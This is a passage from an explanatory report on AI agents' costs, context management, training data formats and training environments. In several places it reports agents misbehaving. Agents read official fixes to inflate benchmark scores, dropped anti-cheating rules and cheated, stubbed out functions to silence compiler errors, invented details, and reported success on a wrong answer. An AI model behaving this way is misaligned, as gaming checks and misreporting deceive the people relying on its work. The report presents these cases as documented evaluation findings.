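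Some apparent gains from higher effort settings came from agents finding the answer rather than working it out. SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of harder software tasks, originally let agents read the project's history, which included the official repair. GPT-5.6 Sol read that repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, and all eight models scored lower at their highest settings.

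Outside these benchmarks, agents that use more computation often don't get better results. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a language model, and the number of hours they used was almost unrelated to the quality of the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that used about 1,000 each. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found that using more tokens reliably led to longer code, but not to better performance. OpenAI's Codex performed comparably to Anthropic's Claude Code at a median cost of $0.60 per run, compared with $4.19 for Claude Code.

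#### Starting cheap

One response is to use more effort only after a cheap attempt has failed. Sun and colleagues ran each model at its lowest effort, checked the result, and retried the failures at the highest effort. They compared this with always using the highest effort:

| Model on Terminal-Bench | Success, always highest effort | Success, retry after failure | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
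| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

The retry method's success rates are higher partly because it gets two attempts at a hard task, while the alternative gets one. The savings are more informative, although retries raised costs for four of the eight models on this benchmark. On corrected SWE-Bench Pro, retries lowered costs for seven of the eight.

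The method works because an outside check shows whether the first attempt failed. When the researchers instead asked the models to choose an effort level from the task description, the results were no more consistent than random choices. Users without a reliable test therefore can't tell how much of the effort they needed, even after a success.

### Are longer tasks getting more expensive?

Time horizons don't measure the cost of running an agent. In his December 2025 essay, Ord asks whether rising costs explain part of the growth in time horizons. By his figures, the largest models had grown by a factor of about 4,000 over the preceding seven years, and the number of tokens generated per task by a factor of about 100,000. If costs grow faster than time horizons, the leading agents become less competitive with people even as they complete longer tasks. Ord compares this to Formula 1 racing,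 which shows what engineers can do at almost any price.

The total cost of METR's tests could not answer the question, because METR lets each agent work until its performance stops improving and sometimes spends many times more than necessary. Ord therefore used the chart of horizon against cost. He divided the budget by the horizon it produced to get an hourly cost, where the hours are those a person would need. An agent's *sweet spot* is the point on its curve where this hourly cost is lowest. Ord defines its *saturation point* as the point where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

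At their sweet spots, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 an hour for the human engineers. Costs rose sharply near the top of the agents' range, to $13 an hour for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 and $350 for o3. Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord took as moderate evidence that exponentially growing spending had partly driven the growth in horizons. If so, practical uses would fall further and further behind METR's figures.

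Ord acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the costs of GPT-5 and o3 from the prices of o1, an older model. He suspected that the true costs of those two models, which account for the most alarming numbers, could be several times lower.

Another problem is that dividing the budget by the horizon can overstate the hourly cost. The budget is a limit on each task, and an agent's horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks. Suppose an agent spends $5 on a typical two-hour task and $40 on an eight-hour one, and reaches its full two-hour horizon only when the limit is high enough for the eight-hour tasks. Ord's method gives an hourly cost of $40 / 2 = $20, but the agent spends only $2.50 an hour on the two-hour tasks and $5 an hour on the eight-hour ones.

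Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a related objection, that a bigger bill does not by itself make an agent less competitive, because a longer task also costs more in human wages. The agent becomes less competitive only if its cost rises relative to the human's. According to the essay, most progress in 2025 probably did not depend on such a rise. A likely exception was the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where developers seem to have found productive ways to use far more computation per problem.

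METR had also reported low relative costs before Ord's essay was published. Rein told AXRP that METR had been giving agents up to about 8 million tokens per task, which on longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as an expert. He did not have exact figures, but the estimate is plausible. Anthropic now charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so 8 million tokens would cost between $32 and $160, depending on the mix. Eight hours of work at Ord's human rate would cost $960. Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to make better use of computation at run time.

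This evidence does not support the idea that agents' longer horizons have mostly come from paying more relative to human wages. Ord's curves still show that the longest tasks any one agent can do are expensive, and that a user who wants an agent to do them will often be better off waiting for the next model.

### The falling price of a given ability

Waiting saves money because prices drop quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen about 40-fold a year, though the rate varied greatly between benchmarks. Providers also cut the prices of existing models. OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026).

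At those rates, the 50-step AutoGPT task that Xiao priced at $14.40 in 2023 would cost 16 cents, with a far more capable model. Total bills can still rise, because users give cheaper agents more and longer tasks and set them to higher effort. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that the cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high, and the number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Across all their models and benchmarks, the highest effort level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks solved at both.

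A user's waiting time may cost more than the tokens. Sun and colleagues valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage. In one comparison, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting. People who do something else while the agent works would lose less.

### Agents and people on the same task

METR (2026) compared the costs of agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that a further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

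Agents then started from a recent record, with more than $10,000 to spend on each run. METR calculated an *expenditure horizon* for each agent, the budget at which a person and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and the highest expenditure horizon was about $3,300. METR's estimate implies that people would achieve a speedup of about 4% for $10,000.

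The comparison is rough and somewhat unfair to the agents, because their costs include computing time for experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, while the $2,500 covers only human labour. METR thought that a more efficient harness would cut costs but probably not raise the largest speedup the agents reached. This suggests that agents can find only some kinds of improvement, so running an agent again after it has found them would not double the gain, even with cheaper tokens.

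Newer models have done better on fresher problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight unpublished AI research tasks. The participants designed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all. To reach the same score, the best expert attempts needed 2.3 times as much GPU time as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The tasks gave quick feedback and, unlike the speedrun, had not been through years of public optimisation.

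For more routine work, the price of the agent is already a minor concern. Human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), while agents built on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $0.94 and $2.39. Those averages leave out the cost of checking and redoing bad work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, considered a more realistic arrangement, in which an expert tries the model, reviews the output and does the job personally if it isn't good enough. With one attempt, and a success rate of s, the expected cost is

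agent + review + (1 − s) × human

A two-hour task costs $240 when done by an expert who earns $120 an hour. If an agent tries it first, the attempt costs $5 and a 15-minute review costs $30. If the agent succeeds half the time, the expert's work on the failures adds an average of $120 per task, for an expected total of $155. Trying the agent first saves money at any success rate above about 15%. Making the agent free would save only $5, but an automatic check that replaced the review would save $30.

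## How do agents handle work longer than their context window?

An average run on some current agent benchmarks produces several hundred thousand tokens, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). Many models can't take in that much text at once, and runs that last for days produce far more. Even before a long history fills the window, the model has to reread it at every step and is more likely to miss or confuse facts in it.

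### How length affects accuracy

Researchers call this loss of accuracy *context rot*. It can make a model's effective context length, the length up to which it still works well, much shorter than its advertised window.

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from course pages and emails into a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed the same while the information the agent had to look through grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96.0% to 14.7%, and GPT-5.2's from 72.0% to 21.3%. One agent looked at the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200 and concluded that none matched. Another read a vibration level of 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Length was only part of the cause, because more information also meant more records to process, and Claude's 200,000-token window could not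 hold the largest cases.

A model uses earlier text through an operation called *attention*. For each new token, it gives every earlier token a relevance score s. The share of attention that goes to the token it needs is

share = exp(s) / (sum of exp(s) over all tokens)

Suppose exp(s) is 1,000 for the needed token and 0.1 for each of a thousand irrelevant ones, so the needed token gets 91% of the attention. Three more tokens that look just as relevant would cut its share to 24%, so a few similar statements can draw more attention away from it than a thousand unrelated tokens.

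In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested how well five small open models retrieve a fact from a long text. Each text contained a statement like "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code for the river. When the rest of a 32,000-token text was random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of the questions correctly. When Liu instead filled the texts with codes for other nouns and different codes for the river, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

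Much of that drop comes from the design of the test, because the model cannot tell which code is right when a text contains two for the river. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens with only one code for the river, the models were still 97 to 100% accurate. The experiment therefore mainly shows that neutral text does little harm in simple lookups. Agents do encounter contradictions, though, such as when an agent has edited a file three times and its history may contain four versions, of which only the last is current.

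Newer models may handle long inputs better. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over networks of facts, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% at 200,000 tokens and 60% at 922,000, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the comparison starts at 200,000 tokens, so it would not show a decline at shorter lengths.

### The cost of rereading

Like AutoGPT's, a modern harness normally sends the history to the model again at each step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, a run of 200 steps sends

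2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 40.2 million tokens

although only 400,000 of them are new. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

Most of this work repeats earlier computation. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a *key* and a *value*. The key determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value is the information passed on to them. Both depend only on the text up to that token, so they stay the same as the history grows. The provider can store them in a *key-value cache* and do the full computation only for new tokens.

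Providers pass on much of the saving. Cached tokens cost roughly a tenth of the normal input price, according to *Silent and Costly* (2026), and caching can cut the delay before a reply by up to 80%. In the example, the 39.8 million cached tokens and 400,000 new ones together cost as much as 4.38 million normal tokens, about a ninth of the original bill. Some discounts are now larger. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones, which would reduce the input bill from $322 to about $11, not counting any charge for storing the cache.

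The discount applies only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. A harness that puts the current time at the top of every prompt therefore pays full price for the whole history each time.

The cache also needs a lot of memory. In a model with 80 layers, each storing 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, each token uses about 0.33 megabytes. The full 400,000-token history needs 131 gigabytes, more than an Nvidia H100 chip has. Very long prompts can also cost more per token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists double input and cache rates for prompts above 272,000 tokens. In the example, this applies from step 137 and raises the cached bill from about $45 to $68.

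### Larger windows

A larger window lets the agent keep everything in context. GPT-6 Astra's window holds 1.05 million tokens, about 130 times as many as the standard GPT-4 of 2023. But a larger window costs more to use, and the model may overlook something in it.

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared context window sizes on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The open model GLM-4.5-Air solved 57.8% with an 80,000-token window and 59.5% with a 160,000-token window. It did just as well as with the larger window, at 59.8%, when it used the smaller one but summarised its work and continued whenever the window filled up.

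### Summarising and restarting

In the second approach, *compaction*, the harness asks the model to summarise its progress when the history approaches a limit, often 90 to 95% of the window. It then starts a fresh context with the summary and tells the model to continue. Cassano and Rush's *Training Composer for longer horizons* describes how Composer, a model from the coding company Cursor, did this while adapting the video game Doom to run on a simulated processor. The model reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000, which covered the goal, the files it had written, the errors it had fixed and the bug that remained.

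Summaries tend to lose exact numbers, exceptions and edge cases first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). Salle and colleagues tested how much these losses matter when agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs and train small models. They triggered compaction, which summarises the earlier context, at limits between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every limit. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers at the higher limits but 0.38 at the lowest. The study covered few tasks and ran each setting twice, but the result makes sense because the agents could recover most of what the summaries left out by rereading their own files.

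The agents could not recover their instructions this way. The prompt for rebuilding programs contained three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary left out about one of these rules and the tenth left out about two, although the harness prompted the model to keep any constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not explain when they began.

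Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the user's requests for features, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. This could be dangerous if, for instance, the lost instruction was not to delete emails without asking. As a simple precaution, the harness can copy the user's messages into the new context unchanged.

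### Notes and retrieval

An agent can also keep information outside the window until it needs it. It may write notes to a file, which preserves only what it thought worth recording, or search its earlier history, which can miss the relevant passage, as AutoGPT's searches did. Zeng and colleagues compared several methods on their office tasks, with 128,000 tokens of information to look through:

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
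|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Deleting old tool results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Compaction | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Notes in files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Processing tool results with code | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

Each figure is based on 75 runs, so a single run changes it by 1.3 percentage points and the smaller differences may be due to chance. Notes helped the two stronger models, but not DeepSeek-V3.2. The last method, in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools and returns only the final result, helped all three. To find products that are low in stock, for example, the program can go through every page of a shop's catalogue without adding those pages to the context.

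It is less clear whether agents benefit from searching their old history. Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find the file. This didn't improve any model's results, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers dropped from 0.38 to about 0.24. However, *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) attributes gains on long tasks partly to the ability to recover earlier material exactly. The tasks may explain the difference, since Salle's agents already had most of what they needed in their working files.

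### Subagents

A main agent can give part of a task to a subagent, which has its own context window and returns only a result. The subagent might read tens of thousands of tokens to produce a one-page answer. The main agent sees only that answer, so it may not notice if the subagent overlooked or misread something.

Anthropic's research system, which also used subagents to search in parallel, did much better than a single agent. But when Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's harness, its success rate fell from 34.0% to 26.7% with subagents. On some tasks, the model launched many subagents without the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself and invented some of the details. Newer models may delegate better. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand.

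### Porting Bun in 11 days

The engineer Jarred Sumner combined several of these methods in May 2026 to translate Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 Claude agents at a time converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and mostly used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, more than 600 times as many as fit in GPT-6 Astra's context window. No single agent had to keep track of all the work, because the instructions, the code and the lists of remaining tasks were in shared files.

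Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a table. After a trial on three files, the agents began on all 1,448. One agent translated a file, two reviewed the translation, and another corrected it. The reviewers had separate context windows, saw only the changed code and had instructions to assume it was wrong.

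The first complete translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the harness sorted by component and divided among the agents. The agents then worked through the failing tests in the same way. In the two days after the first run of the full test suite, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. Early on, agents disrupted each other's work with commands in Git, the version-control program. Some also got rid of compiler errors by replacing functions with placeholders. Sumner dealt with such problems by changing the agents' instructions rather than repairing the code by hand.

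Sumner merged the new version once it passed every test on six platforms, with no tests removed or skipped. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In July, Willison (2026) confirmed that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version inside its coding agent, Claude Code.

At standard prices, the port would have cost about $165,000. Without the discount for cached tokens, which made up 92% of the input, it would have cost about $810,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. The task suited agents unusually well, because the old code specified what each part had to do and the test suite, written in another language, worked for both versions.

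### What has moved from the harness into the model?

The harness triggers compaction, stores the notes and launches the subagents, while the model provider runs the cache. OpenAI now offers compaction and multi-agent orchestration through its API, so developers don't have to build them. The model still selects what goes into a summary or note, and companies increasingly train models to do this well. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction.

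The quality of the summaries affects how often an agent succeeds. When Li and colleagues changed only the model that wrote an agent's summaries, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They then trained models by reinforcement learning on runs that included compaction, applying the reward for completing a task to the summaries as well as the actions.

This training raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate from 59.8% to 66.4%. With the summaries left out of the update, the model reached 64.5%. Much of the gain therefore came from learning to continue after a compaction. Training without compaction but with a window twice as long gave 64.0%. The Chinese company Z.ai has since used the method to train its larger model GLM-5.2. Cursor trained Composer in a similar way and reports that, compared with a carefully written prompt, this halved the errors caused by compaction and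 made the summaries a fifth as long.

Credit assignment is a problem for summaries too, so *RECAP* (2026) adds two training signals aimed more directly at compaction. Rewarding success may also do little to preserve the user's rules. If an agent can break a rule and still pass the final check, training doesn't reward it for keeping that rule in its summary.

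## How was agent training data standardised, and did it help?

To train an agent, developers need recorded trajectories for it to imitate or environments for it to practise in. In 2023 no large public collection of either existed. By 2025 researchers had published more than a dozen sets of trajectories, but the formats differed so much that few academic groups trained on many of them together.

### Why agent data is hard to combine

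Pretraining text needs little conversion, because a novel and a web page both become a sequence of tokens. Agent trajectories also need labels showing which tokens are the agent's actions, because the model should learn to produce only those. The format of these labels differs between datasets.

*AgentOhana* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of how data formats differed. Trajectories from HotpotQA, where an agent answers questions using Wikipedia, are stored as one long string, so a program has to find where each thought, action and result begins. ToolAlpaca, a set of tool-use examples, stores the input, output and result of each step separately, so the program has to combine them to reconstruct the history.

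Commands also differ between harnesses. To edit a file, one harness might require a structured call with the file's name and the new text, while another might require a few lines of Python. A model fine-tuned on one harness's commands may keep writing them in another harness that can't run them. Some web agents receive a page as raw HTML, while others receive an accessibility tree, the outline of text, buttons and links that screen readers use.

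AgentOhana, built at Salesforce, was an early attempt to solve this. It divided trajectories from ten environments into steps, each with an input, an output and the next observation, but kept each environment's own commands. The researchers also had a language model score every trajectory from 0 to 5, because a good final result can hide bad steps. In a simulated shop, one agent tried an invalid click and produced an empty reply before buying the product, and still got full marks. Only 42,600 of the 167,918 trajectories scored 4 or higher. Those averaged 3.1 turns, and 71% came from a single source.

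### The Agent Data Protocol

Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Data Protocol*, went further and translated the commands as well. In their format, known as ADP, a trajectory has an identifier, a list of alternating actions and observations, and a field for extra details such as the source. There are three types of action and two of observation:

| Type | What it records |
|---|---|
| API action | A tool call, with the tool's name and its arguments |
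| Code action | A piece of code and its programming language |
| Message action | Text addressed to the user |
| Text observation | Text from the user or from the environment, with a label for which |
| Web observation | A page's address, HTML, accessibility tree and window size, with an optional screenshot |

API and code actions can also carry a description, which usually holds the agent's reasoning.

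Record 13461 of Code-Feedback, a set of programming conversations, is a simple example of conversion to ADP. The user's request for a Python script that calculates statistical measures becomes a text observation with the source "user". The assistant's reply mixes an explanation with code, so the converter puts the code into a code action and the explanation into its description. The original dataset labels the next message, which contains the script's output, as coming from the user, so the converter has to identify it as coming from the environment. The ADP version ends with a message action reporting success.

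A second program translates this record for a particular harness. For OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, it turns the code action into a call to the tool that runs Python, and the closing message into a call to the "finish" tool. Another harness would get the same content in its own commands.

Automatic checks then confirm, among other things, that tool calls have the right format, that at least 80% of them come with a thought, and that the conversation ends properly. These checks cover only form, so they can miss wrong answers. In record 13461, the script prints a correlation of 3.87, which is impossible because correlations lie between −1 and 1, yet the closing message reports success. A model trained on this record would learn to accept a wrong answer.

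#### How much work does it save?

As a common format, ADP reduces the number of converters needed to use D datasets with A harnesses from D × A to D + A. For 13 datasets and 100 harnesses, that is 113 converters instead of 1,300.

Converting the 13 datasets to ADP took 4,892 lines of code, and converting from ADP to a harness took 77 on average. For 100 harnesses, Song and colleagues estimate 4,892 + 100 × 77 = 12,592 lines with ADP, against 100 × 4,892 = 489,200 without it. The larger figure depends on the assumptions that a direct converter needs as much code as a converter to ADP and that nobody reuses code between harnesses. For the three harnesses the researchers supported, the same calculation gives 5,122 lines instead of 14,676.

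### Did the combined data produce better agents?

Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the combined data, and the models' scores rose by an average of about 20 percentage points. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models. Its last column gives the scores of earlier models of the same size that other researchers trained on one dataset, either SWE-smith or SWE-Gym, which contain bug-fixing runs, or Go-Browse, which contains web browsing runs.

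| Benchmark and harness | Parameters | Untrained | Combined data | One dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | 7 billion | 0.4% | 20.2% | 15.2% (SWE-smith) |
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | 32 billion | 2.2% | 40.3% | 40.2% (SWE-smith) |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | 7 billion | 2.8% | 20.4% | 10.6% (SWE-Gym) |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | 32 billion | 10.6% | 36.8% | 20.6% (SWE-Gym) |
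| WebArena, AgentLab | 7 billion | 4.5% | 21.0% | 21.7% (Go-Browse, different harness) |
| WebArena, AgentLab | 32 billion | 10.9% | 22.9% | – |
| AgentBench operating system tasks, OpenHands | 7 billion | 3.5% | 27.1% | – |
| AgentBench operating system tasks, OpenHands | 32 billion | 27.8% | 34.7% | – |
| GAIA, OpenHands | 7 billion | 7.3% | 9.1% | – |

Comparing against untrained models makes the gains look larger than they are. An untrained model scores close to zero partly because it can't use the harness properly, as the Nebius team also found, and training on almost any relevant trajectories will fix that. Training on SWE-smith alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.4% to 15.2%, so combining datasets accounts for at most five of the 20 points gained. At 32 billion parameters, the combined data beat SWE-smith alone by 0.1 points, less than one task in 500, even though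 it included all the SWE-smith trajectories.

The larger lead over SWE-Gym probably has more to do with the amount of data. SWE-Gym has 491 trajectories, while the combined training set for coding agents had about 30,000 samples. On GAIA, the percentages match 12 and 15 correct answers out of the 165 questions in its public validation set, so the gain may be just three questions.

#### What was in the 1.3 million trajectories?

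ADP's first release contains 1.3 million trajectories, which Song and colleagues describe as the largest public dataset for training agents. About 1.05 million come from Orca AgentInstruct and average 1.3 rounds, so most are a single exchange. Another 100,000 come from the Synatra dataset and average one round. The paper reports an overall average of 10.1 rounds, which weights each dataset equally. Weighting by number of trajectories gives an average of about 1.8.

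The researchers corrected for this in training. They used one in a thousand of the Orca records and one in a hundred from Synatra, and repeated the SWE-Gym runs three times. They also trained the coding agents without the web browsing datasets, and trained the web agents only on those datasets, using about 20,000 samples. The experiments therefore don't test whether a million trajectories help, or whether web browsing data makes a better coding agent.

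#### A fairer comparison

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 30,000 samples from either the combined coding data or SWE-smith alone. The model solved 16.6% of SWE-bench Verified with the combined data and 11.0% with SWE-smith. If each trained model attempted the 500 tasks once, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. But SWE-smith has only about 5,000 trajectories, so the researchers had to repeat each one about six times. The combined data may have worked better because it was more varied or simply because it had more distinct examples.

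Training on one narrow dataset can also make a model worse. One small model scored 7.3% on GAIA without agent training, 0.6% after training only on AgentInstruct, a small mixture of tool-use tasks, and 9.1% after training on the combined data. Mixing datasets seems to protect small models from this decline, and a common format makes mixing easier. The format itself adds no information, and there is only weak evidence that it led to more capable agents when the model already had one good dataset for the task.

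### Environments as training data

A trajectory records a single attempt, so a model that imitates it learns mostly what the recorded agent could already do. When a better model is available, it can generate new trajectories in an environment, and the environment's check of each attempt supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

Harbor is an open-source framework for testing and training agents. Its *Core Concepts* documentation defines a task as an instruction, a container and a test script. The container packages the files and software the task needs, so every attempt starts from the same state. There are two main ways to build collections of bug-fixing tasks.

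#### Finding real bugs

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, collected 64,689 real GitHub issues from 358 Python projects, along with the code changes and tests that had resolved them. Getting the old code to run was the hard part, since each version of a project needs particular versions of other packages. They managed this for 11 projects and kept the tasks where the developers' fix made more tests pass. The resulting 2,438 tasks took about 200 hours of human work and six terabytes of storage.

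The researchers then recorded 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Before fine-tuning, it had repeated the same action three times in a row on 29.4% of the tasks, a problem AutoGPT also had. Fine-tuning reduced these loops in nearly all the model sizes and tests they tried.

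#### Making new ones

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the order. They started with a project that worked and then broke it:

1. An agent installs the project and runs its tests, using at most 100 steps. A person checks the result, which takes about seven minutes.
2. Programs and language models create possible bugs. They may delete a condition, swap an operator, rewrite a function from its description or undo an old improvement.
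3. The test suite runs on each broken version. If at least one test that used to pass now fails, the bug becomes a task. About half of the candidates qualify.
4. A language model writes a bug report from the change, a failing test and the test output.

SWE-smith produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work, although the money covered bug reports for only about 10,000 of the tasks. The human work came to less than two seconds per task, compared with about five minutes for SWE-Gym. Tasks from the same project share a container, which keeps the whole collection to 295 gigabytes.

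Some artificial bugs make better training material than others. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each type of bug, using 507 trajectories per type. The model solved 9.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on undone improvements, 8.8% after rewritten functions and 8.6% after mechanical edits, scores too close to rank. Bugs that a language model inserted on request were clearly less useful, at 5.7%.

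Real bugs may still be more useful per task. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compared SWE-smith with the much smaller SWE-Gym in the same setup and got slightly worse results from SWE-smith. Training on the project's own collection of real changes raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%. That is well above the earlier results, though the newer starting model accounts for some of the difference.

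### What common packaging fixes

A developer who wants to train on other people's environments has to install each one, start and reset it thousands of times, send it actions and collect the scores. If every environment handles these steps differently, the developer spends more effort connecting them than using them.

Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* introduced OpenEnv in October 2025. OpenEnv gives every environment the same three operations: *reset* starts a new attempt, *step* carries out one action and returns the result, and *close* shuts the environment down. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) reports that a committee of nine organisations, including Nvidia, Meta's PyTorch team and the data company Mercor, took over coordinating OpenEnv in June 2026.

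Each environment on the Environments Hub, from the AI company Prime Intellect, is a Python package that lists the other software it needs, so a developer can install a particular version with its dependencies. The same package works for testing and training, since both need tasks, a harness and scoring rules. Prime Intellect used environments from outside contributors to train its model INTELLECT-3.

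Harbor grew out of Terminal-Bench. According to Harbor's *Motivation*, the benchmark's creators were surprised that people were using it for reinforcement learning and for generating training runs, and they had found it hard to manage containers at scale. Harbor connects the common coding agents to cloud services that can run many containers at once.

#### Recording runs in a common format

ADP converts old datasets. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes a format for recording new runs as they happen or soon after. A trajectory is a numbered list of steps, each from the system, the user or the agent. An agent's step can contain its message, its reasoning, its tool calls with their results, and the number and cost of the tokens. Every tool call has an identifier that its result refers to, so a program can match them even when the agent makes several calls at once. A validator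 reports errors such as a missing agent name or a result that refers to a call that doesn't exist.

Later versions of the format added optional fields for the exact tokens a model read and wrote. These matter for reinforcement learning because different sequences of tokens can spell the same text, and training has to adjust the probabilities of the tokens the model actually generated.

Harbor can save runs of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI in this format, and The Go Authors (2026) have published a Go package for reading it. The shared format works across agents, but converting a log to it may lose detail. An agent's own log keeps everything but works only with that agent, according to Harbor.

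### Who builds environments for the leading labs?

Shared formats mostly help people who share data, which the leading labs don't do. For Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, Barber and Denain interviewed or corresponded with 18 people at labs and environment companies and found a growing market for environments that operates largely out of public view. Some labs build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Labs also buy them from specialised start-ups, from data companies that used to sell mainly human labelling, and probably from software companies that know their own products well.

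The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted more than 35 environment companies. Typical prices, from that firm and from Barber and Denain's interviews, are:

| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website, such as a food delivery service | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product, such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with a lab | often six or seven figures per quarter |
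| Exclusive use | four to five times the normal price |

A SWE-smith task costs a few cents, so the labs are paying mainly for quality. Buying a cheap task can end up wasting money, because training on a single task uses about $2,400 of computation, according to an estimate from the environment company Mechanize that Barber and Denain cite. Buyers want tasks that are hard but possible, which a model completes in perhaps one of 64 or 128 attempts. They also want checks that are hard to cheat, and developing those takes many rounds of testing.

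In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Suppliers have grown too. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Most of that money pays for human experts rather than environments, but in July Mercor also bought the environment company Deeptune (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

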